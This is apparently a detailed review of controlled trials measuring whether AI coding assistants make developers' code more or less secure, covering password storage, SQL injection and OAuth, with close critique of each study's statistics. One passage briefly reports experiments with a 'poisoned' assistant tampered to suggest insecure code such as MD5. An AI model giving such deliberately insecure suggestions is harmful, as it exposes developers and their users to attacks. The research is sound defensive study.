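| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
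| Add a student to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

Some of the secure answers didn't work. The paper's percentages imply that 18 of 165 answers with the assistant (11%) were both fully correct and fully secure, compared with 19 of 70 without it (27%). The assistant looks even worse on this measure, the functional-and-secure rate.

The encryption task had the largest gap. Seventeen of the 33 people with the assistant wrote an insecure solution, compared with two of the 14 without it (p = 0.017). Some used ciphers that do little more than swap one letter for another. The signing result comes down to one secure answer in one group and three in the other, though the difference looks large as a percentage.

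In the folder task, the assistant's code usually checked that the file's path began with "/safedir". An attacker can bypass this check with a path such as "/safedir/../secrets", because ".." means "go up one level". Participants who solved the task securely either already knew the proper check or found it while searching the web. Perry and colleagues suggest that participants with the assistant may have searched less. The assistant may therefore have partly replaced web searches, even though these participants could use both.

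The main danger in the database task was SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field. The attack works if the program inserts the user's text directly into its own command, as the assistant's code often did. Perry and colleagues write that 36% of the AI group and 7% of the control group made this mistake (p = 0.041). But their results table lists 21% for the control group, and the control group's figures add up to 100% only with that number. With 21%, the p-value is about 0.3.

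The evidence is also a little weaker than the abstract's phrase "significantly less secure code" suggests. In the statistical model that combined all the tasks and adjusted for people's backgrounds, having the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer, but the p-value was 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. In separate models of each task, none of the assistant's effects remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Never having taken a security course was associated with about as large a drop as having the assistant. Still, answers were less secure with the assistant on four of the five tasks, and its output explains many of the mistakes, so it's reasonable to believe that this version of Codex did some harm.

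On every task, people with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the control group did. Among people whose encryption was insecure, those with the assistant rated its security 3.5 on average, compared with 2.0 for those without it. One participant who was unsure about a key said, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now".

Within the AI group, people who trusted the assistant less wrote more secure code. On the folder task, those with secure solutions gave it an average trust rating of 1.5, and those with insecure solutions gave it 4.0. Of the secure answers, 87% differed substantially from anything the assistant had produced. People who know more about security probably both trust the assistant less and write better code, so this doesn't prove that distrust makes code safer.

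### Two trials in C with little difference

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, gave 58 students two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C. Half of them had an assistant based on code-cushman-001, a less powerful version of Codex. It worked like autocomplete, showing a few lines of grey text that the student could accept or ignore. Everyone could use the internet, including Stack Overflow, but could not ask other people for help. The instructions, as the researchers describe them, did not ask for secure code.

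Programmers must manage memory themselves in C. A program may write past the end of the space it has reserved for a product's name, or keep using memory it has already given back. Either mistake can let an attacker crash the program and sometimes take control of it.

The study used a non-inferiority test, a method from drug trials, to check whether the assistant made security unacceptably worse. The researchers set the largest tolerable increase in severe flaws per line of code at 10%, then tested whether they could rule out a larger one. They could for functions that compiled (p = 0.04). For functions that also passed the basic tests, the result narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.06), although the assisted group's average was 22% lower than the control group's.

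Counting flaws per line makes the assisted group's flaw rate look lower, because their programs were longer, averaging 281 lines compared with 248. The assisted group had 2.21 severe flaws per function, compared with 2.09 for the group without the assistant. The per-line and per-function differences are both small and point in opposite directions, so the assistant probably made little difference to how risky each piece of code was.

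The AI assistant did lead to more code. The assisted group produced 204 functions that compiled and 451 severe flaws, compared with 139 and 290 in the control group. An employer who cares about the total number of vulnerabilities might find these figures less reassuring than the rate.

Sandoval and colleagues also traced where each flaw in the assisted group's programs came from. The students had typed 63% of the flaws themselves and taken 36% from suggestions. Since they had typed about 60% of the code, the model was roughly as error-prone as they were. The exception was one way of mishandling memory when storing an item's name. Of the 24 assisted students whose programs had this flaw, 17 first got it from a suggestion. When the flaw was already in a student's file, the model often suggested it again. The exit questionnaire covered only the students' backgrounds, so the trial didn't measure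 their confidence.

Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023), in *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, tested GitHub's commercial assistant, which also ran on Codex at the time. Their 25 participants were mostly graduate students, and most had never used Copilot. Each had an hour to solve one C problem with Copilot and an hour to solve another without it. One problem was to write a sign-in function, and the other was to write a function that carries out a list of transactions from a file. The researchers told everyone to write secure code and banned other AI tools but did not restrict web use.

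Two graders checked each working program for 11 or 12 types of weakness and scored it from 0 to 100, where 100 means they found none. On the sign-in problem, the median score was 81.8 both with and without Copilot. On the transactions problem, which took people longer, the median was 54.2 with Copilot and 41.7 without.

Asare and colleagues conclude that Copilot may help security on harder problems, but their data hardly support this. It is plausible, as they argue, that people under pressure stop thinking about security and settle for any solution, while Copilot's suggestions stay as safe as before. But the difference on the harder problem is far from significant (p = 0.36) and is based on ten people with Copilot and eight without. The average scores differ by less than one weakness out of 12. Of the seventeen people who got both programs working, eight scored higher with Copilot and nine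 scored higher without it, which is about what chance would produce.

Participants without Copilot were generally less confident about the security of the harder program, which was consistent with their lower scores. On the sign-in problem, confidence and security were unrelated.

### Safer password storage with Gemini, but no clear overall benefit

Jost, Horstmann and colleagues ran the largest of the five trials, reported in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (March 2026). They had 159 developers, mostly freelancers, write part of a Python website where users register, log in, and add or delete links. A third used no AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version, Gemini Advanced. Gemini Advanced came out in 2024, so the models are probably older than you would expect from the paper's date.

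The researchers asked all participants to pay attention to security and let them use any other source. Ninety said they had used official documentation and 84 said they had used Stack Overflow, so the study compares people who mixed several sources with people who did the same but also used Gemini.

Graders scored only websites that worked, giving one point for each of five flaws a website avoided. The table shows the share of these websites with each flaw.

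| Flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Poor checks on what users enter | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Forged requests | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| **Mean score out of 5** | **1.81** | **2.07** | **2.26** |

In cross-site scripting, a site displays one user's text without cleaning it first, so code hidden in the text runs in other visitors' browsers. In a forged request, a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send a command, such as deleting a link, and the site accepts it as if the user had meant to send it. More than nine in ten websites in every group were vulnerable to forged requests. Only four participants mentioned doing anything to prevent them, whereas 19 mentioned SQL injection, which was much rarer. Using Gemini doesn't seem to have protected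 websites against a risk that their developers weren't thinking about.

Password storage improved the most. To get the point, a website had to salt its passwords and hash them with a modern function. Jost and colleagues report a 21.7% improvement, but that is the difference in percentage points, and the share of insecure websites fell by more than half. A rough test on the counts gives a p-value of about 0.01, which probably overstates the evidence a little because this was the largest of five differences. Several participants said Gemini had helped them with hashing, although one reported that its first answers would have stored the passwords as plain text.

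A test for any difference in total score among the three groups gave p = 0.077, above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the trial did not establish a benefit. It did not show that the groups were equal either, because a trial can be too small to detect a real effect.

In the researchers' model, paid Gemini multiplied the odds of avoiding a flaw by 1.54 compared with no AI (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 2.25), and free Gemini multiplied them by 1.31 (0.88 to 1.93). The data are compatible with anything from slight harm to a large benefit for the free version, and with a small to very large benefit for the paid one. The paid version's interval excludes 1, the value for no effect, but its advantage was no longer significant after a correction for comparing three pairs of groups (p = 0.065).

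To show that Gemini made no important difference, Jost and colleagues would have needed a test like the one for the shopping list, with a tolerable difference fixed in advance. Their suggestion that companies may not need to pay for the premium version has the same weakness, because failing to find a difference between the two versions does not show that they are equally secure.

The free version's apparent benefit also depends on excluding people who didn't produce a working website. There were 12 of them among the 53 people with free Gemini, compared with six in the no-AI group and three in the paid group. If each of them is given a score of zero, the mean scores become 1.6 without AI, 1.6 with free Gemini and 2.1 with the paid version.

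The paper's main positive finding is that experienced programmers wrote more secure code, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the text and table give different figures. In the text, an increase of one standard deviation in experience, or about five years, multiplied the odds of a higher security score by 1.43. In the table, the odds ratio is 1.23. Both figures are statistically significant, so the direction of the effect is probably right.

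The table in Jost and colleagues' paper gives only weak support for their conclusion that Gemini cannot fully replace programming experience. The estimated effect of paid Gemini (1.54) is larger than that of five years' experience (1.23), though less precise. The researchers also couldn't assign experience at random, so experienced developers may differ from beginners in other ways.

Participants were about as confident in the security of their websites with AI as without it. On a seven-point scale, they rated it 5.23 without AI, 5.41 with free Gemini and 5.48 with the paid version. All three groups were too optimistic, because a typical website had about three of the five flaws.

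### More working code with Copilot, none of it fully secure

In July 2026, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, who also tested GPT-4 on Java security functions, published *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, a trial with 44 professional developers recruited through a freelancing website. Each did one Java task with Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and another without any AI, so 22 people did each task with Copilot and 22 did it without. All could use the web and knew that the researchers would check their code for security as well as correctness.

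The first task is close to the certificate task in the Android experiment. Participants had to open an encrypted connection to a server using Java's standard library for this purpose, JSSE. The researchers had already added the server's certificate to the computer's list of trusted ones, so Java's default check would accept it. Everyone's code worked, but the graders found three kinds of API misuse:

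- **Old or unspecified encryption standard:** 19 people without Copilot and 18 with it either chose an outdated version of TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS, or didn't say which version to use.
- **Accepting every certificate:** two people without Copilot and one with it did this.
- **No check of the server's name:** all 44 left this out.

The first of these is a strict criterion, because recent versions of Java switch off the oldest protocols by default. The missing name check is a serious flaw, which the Android experiment also tested.

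The second task used OAuth, a system that lets an app use someone's data without learning their password. The user approves the request on a Google page, Google sends the app a temporary code, and the app exchanges the code for an access token. Participants had to write this step for a desktop program that counts unread Gmail messages. The graders found six misuses:

- **Unprotected app secret:** participants wrote the secret that identifies the app to Google into the code or left it unencrypted in a local file.
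- **Unprotected access token:** everyone who chose to save the token stored it without encryption.
- **No "state" value:** nobody included this random value, which ties Google's reply to the user's own request and so blocks forged ones.
- **No authentication of Google:** nobody made the app verify that it was really dealing with Google.
- **No PKCE:** nobody used this safeguard, which proves that the app exchanging the code is the one that asked for it.
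- **Unencrypted connection:** two people without Copilot used plain HTTP, and nobody with Copilot did.

Twenty of the 22 people with Copilot wrote working OAuth code, compared with 10 of the 22 without it (p = 0.007). Copilot made no significant difference to any of the misuses, and no submission for either task was fully secure.

Everyone failed the criterion, so it can't show a difference between the two conditions. Some misuses were more common in one condition than the other, but only by one or two people. The trial therefore shows that Copilot didn't bring professionals up to this standard, but it doesn't rule out an effect on security.

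It also shows how an assistant can add vulnerabilities without making any single program worse. With Copilot, the number of working but insecure OAuth programs rose from 10 to 20. As with the unfinished tasks in the Android experiment, whether that is worse depends on what developers do when they can't get the code to work. Someone who gives up on OAuth might drop the feature or ask users for their Google passwords instead, which would be more dangerous.

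Copilot had no consistent effect on participants' confidence. On the OAuth task, 77% of people with Copilot agreed that they had solved the task securely, compared with 64% of those without it. On the JSSE task, 64% of people with Copilot agreed, compared with 77% of those without it. Across both tasks, participants said their code was insecure in eight of 44 cases without Copilot and three of 44 with it. Mousavi and colleagues did not find this difference significant.

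### Why the trials disagree

The table puts the main results side by side. The security measures differ, so only the comparison within each row is meaningful.

| Trial | People and model | Tasks | Security with AI | Security without AI | Confidence with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | 47, mostly students; Codex (code-davinci-002) | Five short tasks in Python, JavaScript and C | 11% of answers correct and secure | 27% | Higher |
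| Sandoval and colleagues | 58 students; Codex (code-cushman-001) | Shopping list in C | 2.21 severe flaws per function | 2.09 | Not measured |
| Asare and colleagues | 25, mostly graduate students; Copilot (Codex) | Two problems in C | Median scores of 82 and 54 out of 100 | 82 and 42 | Higher on the harder problem |
| Jost and colleagues | 159, mostly freelancers; free and paid Gemini | Website in Python | 2.07 (free) and 2.26 (paid) out of 5 | 1.81 | About the same |
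| Mousavi and colleagues | 44 professionals; Copilot (GPT-4o) | Two tasks in Java | None fully secure | None fully secure | Mixed |

The trials' results conflict less than their abstracts suggest. The harm in the first row and the benefit in the fourth both fall just short of statistical significance, and chance could explain part of the gap between them. Egli and Balebako attribute much of the conflict in this field to inconsistent methods, and these five trials differ in nearly every respect that could affect their results.

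The obvious explanation for the better results with Gemini is a better model. SQL injection rates allow a rough comparison between the Gemini trial and the one by Perry and colleagues. The rate was 36% among people using Codex and 7% to 14% among those using Gemini, compared with 21% among people without AI in both trials. The groups are small, the programming languages differ, and only the Gemini trial left out code that didn't work, but the rates are consistent with newer models having mostly stopped inserting users' text directly into database commands. Asare and colleagues also checked for SQL injection, but nearly every working program for their harder problem had it, with Copilot (nine of ten) or without (seven of eight).

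There is also direct evidence that bad suggestions lead to bad code. Jost and colleagues describe an experiment in which Oh and colleagues gave some of 30 professional developers a "poisoned" assistant, one tampered with to suggest insecure code. Those developers were more likely to write insecure code, so people evidently don't catch everything that is wrong with a suggestion.

The model can't be the whole explanation, because the shopping-list trial used a weaker version of Codex than Perry and colleagues did, and its assistant did little or no harm. The type of task probably accounts for much of the difference. In the encryption and signing tasks, the entire answer is a security function, so one poor choice of cipher or library determines the grade, and a participant could get that choice from the assistant in a single request. In the shopping list, the flaws were spread over 11 functions,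 and the assistant suggested only a few lines at a time to students who typed most of the code themselves.

The effect of programming language is harder to separate from that of the task. Both Codex-era trials that found little difference between groups used only C, and C was also the only language in which Perry and colleagues found no clear harm. These results don't establish that assistants are safer in C. In Perry and colleagues' trial, Codex often returned JavaScript or Go when asked for C, and participants never copied its output directly for the C task. The two groups may have had similar results because both were largely writing their own code.

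How the code was graded could change the ranking even within a single trial. All five teams reviewed the code by hand, three of them after finding automatic tools too unreliable, but they counted different things. The shopping-list assistant looks slightly helpful when measured per line of code and slightly harmful when measured per function. Free Gemini looks helpful if failed websites are excluded and useless if they are counted. Mousavi and colleagues' all-or-nothing standard hides partial improvements that a score out of five would have shown.

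The instructions given to participants don't explain the pattern very well. In four of the trials, including the one with the clearest harm, researchers told participants that security mattered or that the tasks were about security. The shopping-list trial, which didn't raise security, showed little or no harm. No team varied the model, task, language and grading one at a time, so the trials show only that the worst result came from a weak model on a task made up entirely of security decisions.

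Later trials have not clearly replicated the first trial's finding that AI makes developers overconfident. But in the Gemini and Java trials, most people thought their insecure code was secure, whether or not they had an assistant.

### The comparisons that are still missing

Nobody appears to have published a source-only comparison that includes an AI group and grades security.

The closest evidence comes from *Which is a better programming assistant?* (2023), which compared a group using ChatGPT with a group using Stack Overflow. The ChatGPT group wrote much better code for algorithm tasks, with an average score of 38.7 compared with 5.0, and for tasks involving an unfamiliar library (56.2 compared with 27.4). The Stack Overflow group did better at debugging (84.2 compared with 65.9). These scores measure code quality, not security, and the Android experiment showed that doing better on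 one does not predict doing better on the other.

There are also no trials of current models. Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to be the most recent model that researchers have watched professionals use on security tasks. Bappy and colleagues ran those sessions with 15 developers between November 2025 and January 2026. The sessions had no comparison group, so we can't tell from them whether the same developers would have done better or worse with the web alone.

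Tests of AI models without developers suggest that the problem hasn't gone away. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports on a July 2026 study in which Ilya Kabanov tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Checkmarx, which sells tools for finding vulnerabilities, paid for the study and says it had no influence on the tests or the conclusions. Across 200 tasks, the models produced working code far more often than secure code. But people without AI do the same, as all the control groups for the website and Java tasks did. Only a new trial could establish whether developers with one of these models would now do better than developers with only the web.

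## Does an AI assistant produce secure code when nobody asks for security?

Studies of assistants from 2023 and 2024 suggest that they usually don't produce secure code when nobody asks for it, but developers without an assistant did no better. Whether someone asked for secure code mattered much more than whether the developer had an assistant.

In most trials of AI assistants, researchers tell participants that security matters. Clients and managers often don't, so a few teams have compared developers with and without a security instruction. They mostly test password storage, because a registration page works just as well when it saves passwords as plain text, and anyone building one ought to realise that this is dangerous.

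### Before AI assistants, most developers waited to be asked

In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, a 2017 study of 20 students, researchers gave ten students a security instruction. Seven of those ten at least hashed the passwords, and four of the seven followed good practice. The researchers told the other ten students that the study was about how easy Java frameworks are to use, and none of them protected the passwords in any way.

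Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the difference. Eight of the ten students without the instruction said that the task hadn't required security, or that they hadn't known it did. Five of the ten used Spring, the framework with a support library for password storage, and all five showed in interviews that they understood hashing well. In a pilot, some students finished the task, read survey questions about passwords, and then went back and secured their code. One student with the instruction couldn't explain hashing but protected the passwords well by using Spring's ready-made function.

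Many of the students said they would have done better for a real company. In *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) tested that claim by posing as a start-up that had lost its developer. They hired 43 freelancers to finish the registration page of a photo-sharing site and asked about half of them, in the job description, to store passwords securely. One freelancer suspected that the job was a study, so the researchers left that person out of the main comparison.

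On their first attempt, 13 of 21 freelancers with the instruction stored passwords "securely", compared with 4 of 21 without it (p = 0.03 after correction for multiple tests). However, the researchers counted any hashing as secure, and 5 of the 13 had used MD5 with no salt. Only 5 freelancers with the instruction and 2 without it followed good practice, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

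The researchers asked the 18 freelancers whose code stored the password in plain text to store it securely. Twelve switched to hashing, but only four of the twelve followed good practice. One answered "Sure, it's a piece of cake" and added unsalted MD5 within ten minutes. Another asked for an extra €20. Freelancers were also less willing to take the €100 version of the job when it mentioned security (11 of 31 accepted, compared with 12 of 18), which suggests that they saw security as extra work.

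### The instruction still mattered once developers had AI

Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can’t make it any worse*, repeated both studies with AI assistants available. In the larger part, 80 freelancers worked on a similar registration page between February and June 2024, this time knowing it was research.

The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups of 20. They gave one group no special instruction, asked another to use an AI assistant of their choice, asked a third to store the passwords securely, and asked the fourth to do both. They did not bar anyone from using AI.

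Like the earlier studies, this one scored each solution from 0 to 7, with one point for each of these features:

- The program hashes the password.
- It adds a salt.
- It generates the salt randomly.
- The salt is at least 32 bits long.
- The hash is at least 160 bits long.
- The program repeats the hashing enough times to slow down an attacker's guesses. PBKDF2, a standard method that repeats a fast hash, earns the full point at 10,000 repetitions and half a point at 1,000. Bcrypt needs 1,024.
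- The hash function needs a lot of memory, which makes it expensive to try many guesses at once. Argon2 does this, but bcrypt doesn't.

A score of 6 meets normal industry practice, but the points don't closely track how hard the passwords are to crack. A single run of salted SHA-256, a fast hash function, can score 5. PBKDF2 with 65,536 repetitions slows an attacker down far more, but it can also score 5 if its output is too short. The table therefore shows how many people scored 6 as well as the averages.

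| Instruction | Mean first score | Median | Scored 6 | Stored plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 0 | 4 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Use AI | 0.3 | 0 | 0 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Store passwords securely | 4.0 | 5.8 | 10 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Both | 3.3 | 3.5 | 9 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

These results are for first submissions. The means leave out two people whose code didn't work, one in each of the first two groups. The plain-text column includes people who used only Base64, which anyone can reverse. For the last group, the number of people who stored plain text is seven in the paper's text but six in its detailed results and overall total.

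The security instruction made a large difference with or without the AI instruction. After correction for multiple tests, the group asked only for secure storage scored significantly higher than the group with no instruction (p = 0.006) and the group asked only to use AI (p < 0.001). The group given both instructions also scored significantly higher than those two groups (p = 0.048 and p = 0.002, respectively). Because instructions were assigned at random, these differences are good evidence that the security instruction caused the improvement.

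Asking people to use AI had no detectable effect. Average scores were lower among people asked to use it, whether or not they were also asked for security, but neither difference was significant. Yardim and colleagues conclude that the AI instruction did not weaken the security instruction, but with 20 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. The freelancers asked only for security had a higher average than those asked for both security and AI use, although Yardim and colleagues write that the freelancers confirmed an earlier finding with students that asking for both gave the most secure code.

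The randomised comparison is also a weak test of AI itself, because only 28 of the 40 freelancers asked to use an assistant said they did, and so did 18 of the 40 who weren't asked. It measures the effect of telling developers to use AI, which is smaller than the effect of using AI if most of them would have made the same choice whatever they were told.

Random assignment also lets us compare what developers say they would do with what similar developers did. Of the 40 people who received the security instruction, 31 said they would have stored passwords securely without it. In the two groups that didn't receive it, only 6 of the 38 people with working code hashed the passwords on their first attempt.

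### Did the people who chose AI do better?

The freelancers decided for themselves whether to use an assistant, so comparing users with non-users is less reliable than comparing the four groups.

The gap between participants who used AI and those who didn't was largest in the group asked to use AI and not to store passwords in plain text. The 13 who used AI averaged 4.6 on their first submission, while the seven who didn't averaged 0.9 (p = 0.014). Yardim and colleagues take this as evidence that AI improved security. But those seven had ignored the instruction to use AI, and six of them also stored passwords in plain text. Some may have read the task carelessly. Others misunderstood it, since three of the six believed that their passwords were secure.

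The group that was asked only for secure storage gives a fairer comparison, because its members could choose whether to use AI without disobeying an instruction. In that group, AI users averaged 4.2 and non-users 3.7, a much smaller gap.

Among participants who weren't asked for security, using AI appeared to make almost no difference. Across the two groups that got no security instruction, 17 of the 20 AI users with working code stored plain text at first, as did 15 of the 18 non-users. Participants reported their AI use for the whole task, so some of the 20 may have opened an assistant only after the researchers asked them to fix their code.

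The assistant may have been more useful once someone asked for security. As in 2019, the researchers asked everyone who had submitted code that stored passwords in plain text to store them securely, and 35 of 41 sent a new version. In the two groups without the original instruction, 11 of the 17 AI users who got this request ended with a score of 6, compared with 5 of the 15 non-users. Yardim and colleagues found a significant difference in final scores only within the group asked to use AI (p = 0.035). A benefit is plausible because someone who knows what to ask for can get working code quickly, but AI users may also have been more motivated or more skilled.

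The late request was effective overall. In the group with no initial instruction, the average rose from 1.3 to 5.2. This is encouraging for a team that forgot to mention security at the start, provided that someone checks the database before the site goes live.

The comparison with the 2019 freelancers is even weaker. Yardim and colleagues report that average first scores rose from 0.4 to 1.3 without the security instruction and from 1.8 to 4.0 with it, and they attribute the increases to AI assistance. Based on the individual scores in the 2019 paper, the starting averages were slightly higher, at about 0.9 and 2.2, but scores still improved.

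AI can't explain all of the improvement over the 2019 freelancers, because people who didn't use AI also did better than those freelancers. Among participants given neither instruction, non-users averaged 1.4, slightly more than AI users. Non-users asked only for secure storage averaged 3.7. The two studies recruited from different websites, and only the 2019 participants thought they were working for a real client. Libraries and online examples may also have improved in the five years between the studies.

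### How students used the advice they received

The smaller part of the study involved 21 computer science students, who worked in a laboratory between August and November 2023. The researchers gave them the same four sets of instructions and recorded their screens. Only eight students finished with working code, and none of the five without any instruction did, so the group results mean little. The recordings are more useful because they show how good advice was left out of the finished program.

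One student, who had been asked both to use AI and to store passwords securely, asked ChatGPT about hashing. ChatGPT recommended bcrypt with a salt and supplied secure code, but the student couldn't import the extra library it needed. The student wrote, "I cannot add libraries. How would I hash a password". ChatGPT replied with SHA-256 and no salt, which the student used. The final program worked and scored 2.

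The student's second question asked how to hash a password but didn't repeat that the result had to be secure, so the answer met the request but dropped most of the protection. A stronger option was available without an extra download, because Java's standard library includes PBKDF2. ChatGPT gave PBKDF2 code to another student in the same group. A better follow-up would have asked for the safest method available in standard Java.

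Another student also turned down bcrypt to avoid an external library, but had asked earlier for a random salt. ChatGPT again replaced bcrypt with SHA-256, this time with a salt, and the result scored 5. Both students were trying to get past a technical obstacle, not to make the code less secure, like the developers in the Android experiment who understood the safe solution but couldn't get it to work.

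ChatGPT sometimes raised security without being asked, but this didn't always help. When a student told to use only AI asked about password validation, ChatGPT mentioned bcrypt among several suggestions for getting the page to work. The student adopted every suggestion except bcrypt, and later claimed in an interview not to have been aware of security. Another student, who had asked about something else, was advised to hash and salt passwords and carried on with the rest of the task. A security suggestion in a long answer is easy to treat as optional because the program runs without it.

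The only student to score 7 had no security instruction either, but already knew enough to search for hashing and salting. This student found Argon2 through Microsoft Copilot (Microsoft's general chatbot, not GitHub's coding assistant), Stack Overflow and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. OWASP's password storage page recommended a version of Argon2 but had no code to copy. The student looked at a Stack Overflow thread about using Argon2 in Java, then asked Copilot for "java argon2id" and pasted in the result. Links in Copilot's answer helped the student install the library.

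Here the student used guidance to choose a method and an assistant to write the code, which avoids a common problem with documentation. Choosing the method first also made the request to the assistant much more specific. But the student's existing knowledge probably mattered at least as much as the combination of sources, and we can't separate their effects based on one success.

Students could also get good results without understanding them. Two of the students asked to write secure code and use AI didn't know what a salt was, but their passwords were salted because they copied ChatGPT's code. They had asked similar questions, but one received code using bcrypt and the other PBKDF2. The student with PBKDF2 then changed the code, which left it with only 1,000 repetitions, and lost half a point. The student with bcrypt scored 6.

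Fourteen of the 21 students said they didn't trust AI suggestions about security, yet only two checked each piece of AI-written code before using it. One of those two was the student who switched from bcrypt to salted SHA-256.

### When the assistant gives bad advice

Warnings might help developers reject unsafe suggestions. Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) tested this in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, with 76 freelancers and another password-storage task. In three of the four conditions, participants had a ChatGPT-like assistant altered to suggest MD5. The researchers tried prompts about security, warnings about insecure AI suggestions, and password guidelines from OWASP and NIST, the US standards agency.

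These measures raised awareness of security, but 32% of the people notified about the insecure recommendations still accepted weak code. They thought it was secure, and many were confident in their choice. A general warning may not work on someone who already believes MD5 is safe. One of the 2019 freelancers, for example, described passwords protected with it as "almost impossible to compromise".

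Because the researchers chose the bad advice, the experiment doesn't measure how often real assistants recommend MD5. Only three of the 80 freelancers in the 2024 study used MD5 in their final code, and one of them hadn't used AI. The 32% figure shows what can happen when an assistant does recommend MD5, and it suggests that a warning should name the problem and offer a safe replacement.

### Asking for a security review afterwards

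A developer who forgets to mention security can still ask the assistant to review the code it wrote. Mousavi and colleagues tried this after their trial of GitHub Copilot running GPT-4o. They reopened 38 saved conversations and added the request "Please review the code and improve it based on security best practices".

On the encrypted-connection task, this fixed 13 of the 14 cases where the code allowed an outdated protocol, as well as the one program that accepted every certificate. Copilot added the missing check of the server's name in 42% of cases, consistent with 8 of 19 conversations. In 45% of the others, it recommended the check but didn't add it. In those cases, a developer who copied the revised code without reading the explanation would still have had a serious flaw in their program.

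The request was less useful for the Google sign-in task. Copilot advised protecting the app's secret and the user's access token, but its suggestions for storing the token, such as hidden files, were still weak. It didn't mention the missing "state" value and PKCE safeguard, or the failure to authenticate Google. A developer who doesn't know about PKCE may take a completed security review as a sign that nothing is missing.

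The researchers added these requests themselves, so the results show what Copilot could suggest but not how developers would have used it. Participants in the trial knew the researchers would grade security, yet only 7 of 44 mentioned security to Copilot, and five of those seven had copied the wording from the task description.

For the other two participants, the result depended on the follow-up. One told Copilot to act as a security expert, but the code in its first answer still accepted every certificate. Copilot corrected the flaw after the participant asked it to double-check the code for security. The other asked for a security review and received advice about storing credentials safely, but finished the task without acting on it.

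### Do professionals ask newer assistants for security?

In the most recent observations, Bappy and colleagues interviewed 15 professional engineers and then watched 14 of them do a coding task with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each engineer could choose to add a feature that updates user profiles, start a new project, or fix a file-upload bug, and one did all three. None of the task descriptions mentioned security.

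None of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt either, even though they had just discussed it in an interview. The interview should, if anything, have made them more likely to think of it. (One passage in the paper says that 12 of the 14 left it out, but elsewhere the paper says all of them did.)

Only two participants caught security problems that weren't mentioned in the task. One noticed that the profile-update code took the user's ID from the request without checking who was logged in, so anyone could have changed another person's profile by sending a different ID. The other fixed the upload bug and then asked Gemini whether any security concerns remained. Gemini mentioned attacks that could overload the server, which the participant admitted not having thought of.

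The first engineer recognised the flaw by reading the code, while the second found a new concern by asking the assistant a general question. Asking general questions is easier to teach, but the results depend on which problems the assistant detects, as the Copilot reviews showed.

Some engineers avoided starting from a blank prompt. One used detailed templates describing the application's structure and tests, and another wrote a file of standing rules for the assistant before beginning the task. A team could add its password-storage method or access rules to such a file so that developers wouldn't each have to remember them. That seems sensible, but the study didn't test whether doing so makes code more secure.

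Bappy and colleagues argue that AI assistants have led developers to think about security when reviewing code rather than when writing it. Their interviews offer some support, as one engineer admitted to becoming lazier with AI and no longer reading every line. But the coding sessions had no comparison group, so they can't show that the assistant caused the neglect. The students in 2017 also put off security until someone raised it, and they had no AI assistant.

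The engineers may have been less careful than usual because nobody would deploy the code. One was satisfied with the code for the study but said it wouldn't have been good enough at work. The 2017 students made similar excuses, but the 2019 experiment did little to support them.

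## Do AI assistants save time on security tasks, and what do developers learn?

AI assistants can save a lot of time on security tasks, at least when developers use an unfamiliar library, but not every trial has found a saving. The trials mostly measure the time to working code, which may not be secure. The newest model in the timed security trials is GPT-4o, from 2024.

### Why one trial found a large saving and another found none

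In the Java trial by Mousavi and colleagues, professionals with Copilot took about half as long as those without it on the simpler task and just over a third as long on the harder one. Jost and colleagues found no significant difference in time between developers who built a website with Gemini and those who built it without AI.

| Task | Average minutes with AI | Average minutes without AI | Working code with AI | Working code without AI |
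|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connection (Copilot) | 14 | 26 | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| OAuth access to Gmail (Copilot) | 23 | 62 | 20 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Website with user accounts (Gemini) | 144 across all groups | 144 across all groups | 41 of 53 (free), 50 of 53 (paid) | 47 of 53 |

The Copilot paper reports no statistical test for the times and doesn't make clear whether the OAuth averages include people whose code never worked. Either way, the 62-minute average without Copilot is probably less than a typical developer would need. If it covers only the ten who succeeded, it leaves out the people who found the task hardest. If it covers all 22, it includes 12 who stopped before they had a solution, and the group spent about 136 minutes per working program, compared with 25 minutes for the group with Copilot.

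Participants in the Copilot trial had two hours for both tasks and didn't need working code to get paid. Those in the Gemini trial had two days. A slow developer who runs out of time under a short limit may still finish under a longer one, so the same assistant could improve the success rate in one trial and the average time in another. However, the different time limits don't explain why the Gemini trial found no difference in time.

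A likelier explanation is that the Gemini trial measured time too imprecisely. Participants worked unsupervised and reported in a later survey how many minutes they had taken. Their answers ranged from 1 to 800, and one minute is hardly believable for a task that involved writing four functions. The standard deviation was 129 minutes. With that much variation and 53 people per group, two groups could easily differ by 25 minutes through chance, and the trial could have missed a real saving of half an hour.

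Some people in the group without AI may also have used it secretly. Jost and colleagues excluded seven who admitted to it, but could not check the rest. In the first two pilot studies for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), about 35% and 25% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. Mousavi and colleagues recorded participants' screens and excluded people who appeared to break the rules.

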